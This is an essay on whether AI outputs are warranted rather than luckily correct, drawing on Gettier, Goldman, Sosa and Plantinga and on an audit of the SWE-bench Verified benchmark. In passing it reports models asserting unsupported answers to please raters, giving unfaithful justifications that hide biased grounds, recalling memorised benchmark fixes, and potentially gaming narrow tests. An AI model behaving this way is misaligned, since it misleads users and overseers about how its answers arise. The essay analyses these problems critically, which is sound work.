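# What makes an AI system's output warranted rather than merely correct

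## True, lucky and warranted outputs

In epistemology, the study of knowledge, philosophers have long distinguished true claims from claims that someone has good grounds to make. The same distinction applies to an AI system's outputs. An output is correct if its claim is true, however the system arrived at it. It is warranted if the process that produced it responded to the evidence for the claim. Warrant comes in degrees, and theories differ over what it requires.

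Take the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", which is true. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could print it in answer to a question in at least five ways:

1. A guess. The model has picked up only that the bridge dates from the early twentieth century, and 1932 is the year that happens to come out.
2. Recall. Many of the texts in its training gave the date, and the model reproduces it.
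3. Reading. A search tool supplies a web page about the bridge, and the model takes the year from the page.
4. Recall with a page attached. The model reproduces the year from its training, a search then turns up a page with the same year, and the answer goes out with a link to that page.
5. Calculation. The question comes with a note that the bridge's fiftieth anniversary fell in 1982, and the model subtracts.

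A grader who checks only the year gives all five outputs full marks, but changing the question or the sources would reveal differences between them. If the question were about a different bridge, the guess would probably be wrong. If the page had a misprint, the answer read from it would be wrong, while the recalled answer would still be right. If the note gave a different anniversary, only the calculated answer should change.

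### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a simple neural network transforms each list. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities. In pre-training,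 the developers' software feeds the model the start of a passage and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In fine-tuning, the developers reshape the model's answers, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate several answers to the same prompt and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated higher.

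Pre-training doesn't label sentences as true. A model learns a date because the date appears in its training texts. Its parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone, without reading a source. On this view, guessing and recalling are the same operation, since in both the model assigns probabilities to years and a program picks one. When a model recalls that something happened in 1932, it puts nearly all the probability on that year because its training texts gave that date consistently, whereas when it guesses, it spreads the probability thinly over two or three decades and the program happens to pick 1932.

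In retrieval, a search component takes the question, or a query the model has written, finds passages in a database or on the web, and places them in the prompt. The model then runs as before, except that attention can also draw on the retrieved text. But for a famous bridge, the model's weights would have produced 1932 without that text, so having it in the prompt doesn't show where the year came from.

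A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before or with its answer. Every token the model writes goes back into the prompt, so an early step can help the model produce a later one. For example, once the model has written "1982 minus 50 is", 1932 is an easy continuation. A step can also have no effect on the answer, as when a model that has firmly memorized the date writes out the subtraction but would have given the same year without it.

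### Knowledge, luck and the word "warrant"

Philosophers came to this problem by way of people. What does a person need, on top of a true belief, in order to know something? One standard answer was justification, and Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set it out as three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

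Edmund Gettier cited close variants of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief from two well-known philosophers of the time. Roderick Chisholm wrote of "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer of "the right to be sure". Gettier then showed in three pages that a belief can meet the conditions in these definitions without being knowledge.

His argument needs two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that someone who correctly deduces a claim from a justified belief, and accepts the claim for that reason, is justified in believing it too.

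Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and by the rule about deduction he is justified in believing that as well. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. His conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he only counted the ones in Jones's.

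A language model can also be right by luck. Suppose it is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and its search tool returns a page about a different bridge that opened in 1932, under a heading that wrongly identifies it as the one in Sydney. The model copies the year. This kind of evidence is usually reliable, but here the answer is right only because the two bridges opened in the same year.

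*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) finds a similar problem built into AI agents, systems in which a model calls tools and acts on the results. According to the paper, common agent frameworks erase the boundary between what a system has observed and what it has generated, so a proposition can be treated as knowledge even though its justification has no connection to the fact that would make it true. The paper calls this an architectural form of the Gettier problem, but it is closer to a guess. Smith had real evidence about Jones, whereas a sentence that a model made up and another component recorded as an observation may have no evidence behind it at all.

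If justification won't do as the missing ingredient, or won't do alone, it is useful to have a neutral name for whatever will. Alvin Plantinga used "warrant". He surveyed the rival accounts in *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993), which the Gifford Archives describe as the first book of a trilogy, and restated his position later in the chapter *Warrant: The Sober Truth*. Warrant there is the "further quality or quantity", possibly one of degree, enough of which separates knowledge from mere true belief. The definition leaves open what the quality is, so people with opposed theories can use the word without talking past each other. (Plantinga's own theory fills it in with properly functioning faculties that aim successfully at truth.)

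Plantinga's chapter describes beliefs that are true by luck in different ways. A climber who has travelled two thousand miles and is desperate for good weather believes that tomorrow will be sunny, although the forecast calls for rain, sleet and snow. The forecast turns out to be wrong, so his belief is true, but he had no evidence for it. Someone else glances at a clock that reads 3:43 and correctly believes that it is 3:43, but the clock stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. This person formed the belief in a sensible, everyday way, and the luck was in when the clock had stopped. The guessed bridge date is like the climber's belief, and the date from the mislabelled page is like the belief about the time.

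Plantinga used "warrant" for what turns a true belief into knowledge. Here, an output can be warranted but false if it responds well to the evidence, as when a model correctly reads a careful reference work that contains a misprint.

### Having evidence and using it

Suppose a juror in a burglary trial votes to convict. The fingerprints, camera footage and testimony all point to the defendant. She had already made up her mind when he walked in, out of prejudice against people like him, and would have voted the same way without any evidence. The verdict is correct and she has excellent evidence for it, but her vote is not based on that evidence.

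Philosophers call the missing relation basing. It holds between a claim and the reasons that actually produced it, as opposed to reasons that merely support it. Gettier relies on it when he writes that Smith "bases his belief" on a count of the coins in Jones's pocket. A juror can have good reasons for a verdict but reach it for other reasons, and an observer who sees only the verdict and the file cannot tell whether this happened.

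An AI system can be in a similar position to the juror. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that conducts job interviews, recommends whom to hire and justifies its recommendations. The model might be using race or gender improperly while giving entirely different, perhaps perfectly good, grounds in its justifications. They cite earlier work that found a model's decisions are very easy to justify in ways that are not faithful to how the model works.

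In the bridge example, the answer with a page attached afterwards has this flaw. The page supports the date. It played no part in producing it. That doesn't make the answer worthless, since recall from many agreeing texts may be a decent basis in its own right, and then the answer has whatever warrant the recall gives it. What it lacks is the warrant that the link advertises. A reader who thinks "the model looked this up" has been misled about the process while learning a true date. (Tests of citations try to catch this, for instance by changing the source and watching whether the answer changes.)

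### The state, the output and the reader's belief

Plantinga and Gettier wrote about people's beliefs. With a language model, three different things might be warranted, and it helps to specify which one is meant.

The model's internal state here means whatever inside it marks a claim as true or likely before it produces any text. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling such a state belief-like: it should be accurate, be coherent, work uniformly across subject areas, and help determine what the model outputs. All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no state in a language model meets them. Asking the model is a weak substitute for examining its internal state. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right, and more recent ones suggesting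 that they cannot report their confidence in a claim in a way that obeys the basic axioms of probability.

The output itself, the sentence on the screen, can also be correct without being warranted. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a preprint, reports a transcript from October 2024 in which a commercial model said the time in Tokyo was 3:47 in the afternoon. The model had no access to a clock, and it withdrew the answer when the user pointed this out. If the time really had been 3:47, the answer would have been correct but no better grounded. We can judge this without knowing anything about what went on inside the model, except that it received no information about the time.

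A reader's warrant for believing an output is separate from the output's own warrant. Suppose a chatbot gives the date "1932" to someone who has checked fifty of its other dates and found one mistake. She has reasonable grounds for believing it, but if the date is a correct guess, she is like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. A reader who believes anything on a screen lacks such grounds, even when the model drew the date from the best page in the archive.

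Different questions about warrant fall on different candidates:

| Question | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| How often does this type of process yield truths, and would the answer have differed had the facts differed? | The output |
| Can the model tell a known answer from a guess? | The internal state, and the confidence that the output expresses |
| Does the source support the claim, and did it influence the claim? | The output |
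| Do the reasoning steps establish the answer? | The output |
| Did the stated reasoning produce the answer? | The match between internal state and output |
| Is an explanation necessary? | Mainly the reader's belief |
| How much should a grade depend on the process? | The output, together with what produced it |

### The objection that models have no concern for truth

One might object that it is confused to ask whether a language model's output is warranted, because warrant belongs to believers, or at least to things that care whether they are right, and a model is neither. The best-known version of this objection is the article *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024). The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which requires attending to the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt notes that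 bullshit "need not be false", in a passage reprinted in Language Log's blog post about the article, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, so the charge applies to a model's correct answers as well as its false ones.

Hicks and colleagues separate hard bullshit, in which the speaker means to mislead the audience about his aims, from soft bullshit, in which he doesn't. They are not confident that chatbots have intentions, but they argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit either way because it is indifferent to the truth of its output. If it has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have reflect its designers' goal of producing text that reads like a human's. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) similarly holds that the meaning of the strings cannot matter to the system, so truth and accuracy are not relevant criteria for its responses. DeVilling blames RLHF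 in particular. Human raters tend to prefer a full, confident answer to "I don't know", and a model trained on their ratings learns to make a good impression whether or not it has evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein think the general argument wrongly infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model trained to predict text might track the truth for a similar reason. If its weights encode when the bridge opened, it will better predict every passage that mentions the opening. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that it is a serious possibility.

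Hicks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that true sentences may be more likely continuations than false ones, but reply that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance without caring about truth. They seem right that this doesn't require caring. But warrant, in the sense that applies to outputs, requires only that the process respond to the evidence, and it can do that without caring either. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives a correct reading in a room at 20 degrees, and so does a working one. We can trust only the working one, because its reading responds to the temperature, and we don't need a theory of what thermometers believe to know this.

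*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index", which scores how weakly a model's claims are related to its beliefs. A model that lied systematically, asserting the opposite of what it believed, would score low because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The paper compares scores before and after interventions such as RLHF. If training can change the score, indifference doesn't follow from being a language model. A strict sceptic who denies that models have beliefs won't accept the index, though, because computing it requires an estimate of those beliefs.

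A different strategy leaves out the speaker's attitude. In *Output first*, a set of talk slides, Wyatt reports an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) that the account of Hicks and colleagues equally condemns a list of five articles that ChatGPT invented and a report by Claude, another chatbot, that found real flaws in a draft paper. Gunkel and Coghlan add that models fine-tuned for correctness do appear to track truth. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This distinguishes the invented list from the useful report, but it doesn't distinguish between the bridge answers, because the lucky guess serves someone who wants to know the year as well as the page does. The five answers are identical sentences, so telling them apart requires looking at what produced them.

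Wyatt also defines a "bullshit-conducive process" as one that produces bullshit more often than not. This definition refers to frequency and doesn't mention beliefs. DeVilling, though severe about RLHF, also holds that one can evaluate an output "without attributing mental states to the system". The critics may rely on this more than they notice. When they complain that a chatbot asserted the time in Tokyo without justification, they are applying a standard that an output from a model connected to a clock could have met.

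All that remains of the objection is a burden of proof. Anyone who calls an output warranted has to show that the process that produced it responds to evidence, because neither next-token prediction nor high user ratings guarantee this. The burden is harder to meet under Plantinga's theory than under most others, because his theory requires that the faculties behind a belief have truth as their purpose.

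### What philosophers and computer scientists think

A further question is whether a model could know that the bridge opened in 1932. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked about 100 people (105 in the detailed results) questions of this kind. They recruited the respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts; 50.4% identified as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. The respondents read a scenario in which forensic and DNA analysis establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about what it is to know this, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Each statement expressed a definition drawn from a philosopher. Below, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

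| Definition, as Fierro and colleagues paraphrase it | Philosopher cited | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, where a belief must fit with whatever follows from it | Sartwell | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Nozick | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic, with no analysis into belief and justification | Williamson | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
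| Belief that arises from intellectual virtue | Zagzebski | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that facilitates correct predictions | Austin | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The respondents were reacting to one-line versions of long arguments. Robert Nozick is better known for a theory on which knowledge tracks the truth than for defending justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues note that they left the demand for coherence out of the survey for brevity, and that the word "useful" in the statement about predictions may have misled people. Still, the definition that takes into account how a belief came about did best among philosophers and tied for first among computer scientists.

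Most respondents in both groups accepted that non-human entities can know things, but 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists did not. Among philosophers, 33% wanted a different definition of knowledge for non-humans and 30% wanted the same one, compared with 44% and 34% of computer scientists. Asked whether the language models of 2024 had knowledge in practice, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes, a difference of about one person in a sample of only about 38. Asked whether language models can have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of computer scientists.

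Fierro and colleagues also tried the definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. Asked directly, the model said that they are, but it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. On the coherence standard, this contradiction means that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. On the predictive standard it does know, because "mammals do not lay eggs" holds most of the time. The model's answer also counts as justified true belief, because Fierro and colleagues accepted correct steps as a justification. When asked to explain step by step, the model defined mammals, matched the platypus against the definition and reached the right conclusion. But it had already given the same answer to the plain question without any steps. As in the juror example, the question is whether those steps had anything to do with the first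 answer, and showing that they are correct does not settle it.

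## Reliable processes, and being right because of them

We need a record of many answers to tell whether a correct one came from luck. Someone who guesses the years bridges opened will get most of them wrong, while someone who looks them up in good reference works will get most of them right. Reliabilism, a family of theories in epistemology, builds on this difference. The best-known version, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it usually produces true beliefs.

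### Goldman's theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman set out to explain what makes beliefs justified without using terms that already imply a judgment about justification, such as "evidence" or "good grounds". He allowed himself only terms such as "believes", "true" and "causes".

He began with counterexamples to theories that ignore where a belief came from. In one, a man called Humperdink has studied logic with a fraud, who taught him that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement and believes it because of this rule. He doesn't notice that its seventh part is "I exist", which makes the whole statement true whenever anyone believes it. So he couldn't have been wrong, but he isn't justified, because a worthless rule caused his belief.

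Goldman concluded that a theory of justification has to refer to what causes a belief. To find out which causes justify beliefs, he compared bad ones, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with good ones, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. The bad ones produce errors much of the time, while the good ones mostly produce true beliefs. Justification therefore depends on how reliable the process behind the belief is, and it comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses mislead more often. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, but he held that the process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

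Reasoning needs a different test, because even perfect reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true, and he holds that its output is justified only if its inputs are justified too. Similarly, when a model answers from a retrieved page, even an accurate reading justifies the answer only if the page's claims are justified.

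On this theory, whether a belief is justified also depends on its whole history. A person may have learned a date from an excellent book and forgotten the book. On Goldman's view her belief is still justified, although she can no longer defend it. Similarly, a model answering from parametric memory can't list the texts from which it learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, but this doesn't count against its answer if the texts were good and it learned from them reliably.

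Goldman wrote about beliefs, but a natural way to apply his theory to AI is to count an output as justified if the system answers similar questions correctly often enough. This is attractive because we can ask the system many questions and count the correct answers, without deciding whether it has beliefs or finding out what happens in its layers. The difficulty is deciding which questions count as similar.

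### The generality problem

Suppose someone asks a model where the granite on the pylons of the Sydney Harbour Bridge came from, and it correctly answers Moruya, a coastal town south of Sydney. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model is right on 92% of all questions, 99% of questions about common facts and 55% of questions about rare ones. This question could count as common because the bridge is famous, or as rare because few texts mention the quarry. One could also divide the rare facts further, into those that appear somewhere in the training texts and those that don't.

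| Class that might contain the granite question | Share of correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| All questions | 92% |
| Common facts | 99% |
| Rare facts | 55% |
| Rare facts that the training texts mention | 90% |
| Rare facts that the training texts don't mention | 20% |
| This question, asked once | 100% |

Most people would accept a process that is right 99% of the time as reliable enough and reject one that is right 55% of the time, but here the model ran only once and gave one answer.

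Goldman saw that only a type of process can be right 80% of the time, and that a type defined so narrowly that it has a single instance is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, developed this into one of the main objections to reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain belong to the type "visual process", and also to the type "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction". The second type is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is glass. Until reliabilists specify which type matters, their theory doesn't imply anything about whether Smith's belief, or anyone else's, is justified.

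Earl Conee and Richard Feldman demand a general rule for choosing the type. The rule has to give plausible verdicts, and it can't depend on a judgement about the quality of the evidence, since reliability was supposed to explain that. They compare a theory without such a rule to someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but identifies suitable horses by checking which ones won. Classifying the granite answer under "common facts" because it turned out to be correct would be the same mistake.

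Everyday language is one place to look for a rule. Conee and Feldman reply that everyday types are too numerous and too broad. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes later work that is more favorable to this approach. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators found that people naming an object overwhelmingly pick the same middle level, "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Erik Olsson suggested that people might also converge when they describe how someone formed a belief, and experiments by Jönsson support this. For a language model, the everyday descriptions would presumably be "it looked it up", "it remembered" and "it guessed". But "it remembered" covers both facts the model recalls almost perfectly and facts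 it gets right half the time, so it is too broad in the same way as "a hasty glance".

Other reliabilists look to psychology. Beebe proposed starting with all the cases that use the same information-processing procedure and dividing them until no further division makes a statistical difference. By this rule, the 92% class is too broad because it splits into 99% and 55%, and the 55% class is too broad because it splits into 90% and 20%. Dutant and Olsson object that the rule either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. The last row of the table illustrates the second problem, since nothing in the rule prevents dividing the questions into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Lyons's version allows only divisions by variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision, which rules out dividing by whether the answer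 is true. This version suits language models fairly well, because a model runs the same calculation for every question, but its success plausibly depends in regular ways on how often the training texts stated a fact and whether the prompt contains a passage about it.

Another reply, from Comesaña, is that rival theories also need to specify what a belief is based on, and he argues that they will run into the same difficulty. Goldman later added an example from outside epistemology. Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and a friend who watches her can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. That seems right, but if he has watched her shoot from only one spot, he has learned little about her chances from the other end of the court. Similarly, chatbot users have often seen a system handle only a few kinds of question, which tells them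 little about how reliable it is on other kinds.

Which rate counts for the granite answer depends on whose warrant is in question. A user who knows only that this model answered the question should give the answer a 92% chance of being right. If she also knows that the fact is obscure, she should give it 55%. The output's own warrant depends on how the model produced it, so the relevant rate is 90% or 20%, even if nobody can find out which. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the actual one, from global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a method. Warrant for a single output seems to require local reliability.

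### Magnus's doubts about a single truth ratio

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that it makes little sense to give a single percentage of true outputs for a chatbot. A figure for ChatGPT would imply nothing about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Developers also keep changing each chatbot by retraining it and adjusting its settings. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, they may have improved it in general or just patched that one fault. The rate also depends on the topic, the exact wording of the prompt and the earlier conversation.

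P. D. Magnus illustrates the last point with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. Throughout 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 replied that it had no information about the thesis. But if Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it could answer well and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. One answer named the thesis's three proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

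The example shows a weakness in a common way of testing a source, which is to check it against what one already knows. An ordinary source that passes this test can probably be trusted somewhat further, since it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ran out exactly where one's own did. But a chatbot's success on one topic is little indication that it will be right on another. The reader who checked fifty of a chatbot's dates for famous events has good grounds for believing a fifty-first about an equally famous event, but much weaker grounds for believing the date it gives for a village bridge.

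Magnus's reasons show that a chatbot's success rate varies with the conditions, but not that it has no rate under given conditions. Frise, raising a similar problem for reliabilism, notes that weather forecasting has improved over the past twenty years. We can still ask how reliable today's forecasts are. Similarly, a success rate is meaningful for a fixed version of a model, a stated kind of question and a stated way of asking. Users rarely have that figure for the question in front of them, though they can usually find a benchmark score.

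### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a procedure for marking the answers. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain the statistics that would justify reading its score as a measure of reliability. Suppose an examiner draws N questions at random from some population of questions, and a model that the developers have already finished answers them. The share it gets right is then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how often the estimate will be off by δ or more:

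P(|score − accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 questions, the chance of an error of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. With 100 questions, the formula gives no useful limit.

This guarantee covers only the population that supplied the questions. The model in the invented example scores 92% when 84% of the questions concern common facts. For a user who asks about rare facts 80% of the time, the same model is right only 64% of the time. Grote and colleagues call such a difference between test and use a distribution shift. It can also happen when the world changes. As the virus behind COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms lost their value for predicting the disease.

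A model can also score well by a method that fails elsewhere, which Grote and colleagues call shortcut learning. In a well-known case, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by checking whether there was snow in the background. More test photos with the same pattern of backgrounds would only have confirmed its high score.

The guarantee also fails if the developers used the test questions to train or choose the model. Strictly speaking, a test set can be used only once, because developers who adjust the model after seeing its score are starting to fit it to those questions. Grote and colleagues ask whether models trained on almost the whole internet can be tested on unseen material at all.

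### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was once a standard test of programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each from a real issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change that must pass every hidden test. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier one, with three reviewers for each task. Epoch AI, a research organization, now labels it "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of models' results.

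The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark itself, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the total) that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks (the task counts below are calculated from the percentages).

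| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details of implementation that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the task description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The narrow tests in one task import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another task, with wide tests, the original programmers had fixed three problems at once. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

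The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", so the real maximum may be higher. The flaw rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because the auditors picked tasks that a model had trouble with.

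Flawed tests make scores too low, whereas training on the test material makes them too high. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One of these, from the Django project, requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 correctly placed the parameter's introduction around Django 4.1.

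To find out how common this was, OpenAI used another model, GPT-5, to question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and a second one checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task description, word for word on some tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so one can't simply subtract the effect from the scores. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases.

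This is the generality problem again. "Fixing a reported issue" covers both working out a fix from the code and recalling the one the project's programmers wrote. Both count toward a score of 80.9%, but a company with a new bug in its private code needs to know how often the model can work out a fix.

### Sosa's archer

A process with a high, honestly measured success rate can still produce a correct answer by luck. Suppose answers taken from the top search result are right 95% of the time. That process is reliable, but the model that copied 1932 from the mislabelled page was still right only by coincidence.

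Ernest Sosa's virtue reliabilism adds a condition that excludes such cases. *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) illustrates it with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose an expert shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the wind put the arrow there. For Sosa, a belief is likewise apt if it is true because the believer was competent, and apt belief is the basic kind of knowledge.

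Gettier's Smith reasons competently and reaches a true conclusion, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket. In the search example, the false heading misleads the model, like the first gust, and the coincidence of dates makes its answer correct anyway, like the second. A success rate counts this answer the same as one that the model read off a correctly labelled page, whereas aptness can distinguish the two because it is a property of each individual answer.

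This account depends on what "because" means. If a model copies the right year from an accurate page, its answer is right mostly because of the page's author, and it isn't obvious how much the model has to contribute for the success to count as its own. GPT-5.2's use of "edit_only" raises a different difficulty. The model got the parameter right because it remembered something about Django, which is a real competence but not the one the benchmark was supposed to measure. So one has to specify a competence before asking whether an answer is apt, much as a reliabilist has to specify a type of process.

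One view is that a system trained to predict text and please raters can still give apt answers. A competence is a disposition to succeed under suitable conditions, and training can create one whatever the developers rewarded. If a model is disposed to get well-documented dates right, and correctly answers 1932 because of that disposition, its answer is apt.

The opposite answer starts from what the model was trained to produce. If training aimed it at likely or pleasing text, the model is like an archer who aims at an apple that usually hangs in front of the bullseye. He often hits the bullseye, and with skill, but he isn't trying to. We can test the model by asking questions to which the popular answer is false, which is like moving the apple. If it still gives the true answer, it has a competence that a tendency to produce popular text can't explain, but if it repeats the popular error,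 it was accurate only where the popular answer was also true.

### Plantinga's design plan

Alvin Plantinga attacked reliabilism with a case in which a process can't fail and still seems worthless. A man has a brain lesion that causes him to have many beliefs, most of them wildly false. It also causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this, since he hasn't noticed any symptoms or seen a doctor. The belief is true whenever a lesion causes it, but he doesn't know that he has a lesion.

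A chatbot could have a similar defect. Suppose a software fault makes it print nonsense that occasionally includes the sentence "This system has a fault". Whenever the fault produces that sentence, the sentence is true.

A reliabilist can reply that the relevant type of process is broader, since the lesion mostly produces false beliefs and the fault mostly produces nonsense. Goldman suggested a restriction that also favors broader types, on which a process counts only if it can take inputs with any content. He introduced it to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. But any such reply needs a rule for choosing types, so it faces the generality problem again.

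Plantinga's solution, in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), has four conditions. A belief has warrant if

- the faculties that produced it are working properly,
- the environment is similar enough to the one for which they were designed,
- the part of the design plan that governs the belief has true belief as its purpose, and
- the plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way in such an environment are very probably true.

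The lesion fails the first condition, and so does the chatbot's fault. But if an engineer had deliberately built the same circuit as an alarm, the sentence "This system has a fault" could meet all four conditions, even though the same events would produce it. Anyone who finds this odd has a reason to prefer Sosa's account, on which a competence counts no matter how it came about.

The second condition resembles the statistician's worry about distribution shift. A model designed to work with a search tool is in the wrong environment if the tool is switched off. The fourth condition again requires reliability, but uses the design plan to pick out the type of process. That might solve the generality problem for a radio, which has a circuit diagram. The developers of a language model specify how to train it, but nobody writes a plan for how it recalls where some granite came from.

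The third condition is the hardest for language models. Magnus sides with the critics who deny that chatbots have any concern for truth, which implies that chatbots fail this condition. He argues that a chatbot has a model of what people write but no model of the world, so an instruction to answer truthfully is just more text to continue. He discusses an apparent counterexample, in which a model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training texts mix game records with everything else people have written about Othello, both the game and Shakespeare's play, so any model of the game it has is only part of its model of discourse.

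Training on human ratings strengthens this negative answer. Plantinga observes that a seriously ill person may be more optimistic about recovery than the statistics support, and that a healthy mind may be supposed to work this way, because optimism helps people survive. The belief still lacks warrant, since its purpose is survival. Similarly, if raters reward a model for sounding sure, its confident answers come from a system that works as designed, but for a purpose other than truth.

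The positive answer relies on a different account of purpose. Plantinga's standard example of a design plan is an artefact's, but he allows that undirected evolution might supply one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Graham's related theory draws on Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, who explain a thing's function by its history. On such an account, the heart's function is to pump blood because that is how hearts helped our ancestors. Training keeps the weights that encode 1932 because they improve prediction, and they improve prediction because most passages about the bridge give the true year. So the truth of the date helps explain why the model has those weights. But weights that encode a popular myth also improve prediction, so training keeps them too, even though the myth was never true.

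Developers can also aim at truth more directly, by rewarding a model only when it solves a mathematical problem correctly or writes code that passes tests. But this works only as well as the grading. If developers rewarded a model for passing tests like the 49 narrow ones in OpenAI's audit, it would learn to guess function names. A model as a whole therefore neither meets nor fails Plantinga's third condition. A single answer can contain a well-documented date, which has a fair claim to meet it, and a confident tone that raters happened to like, which does not.

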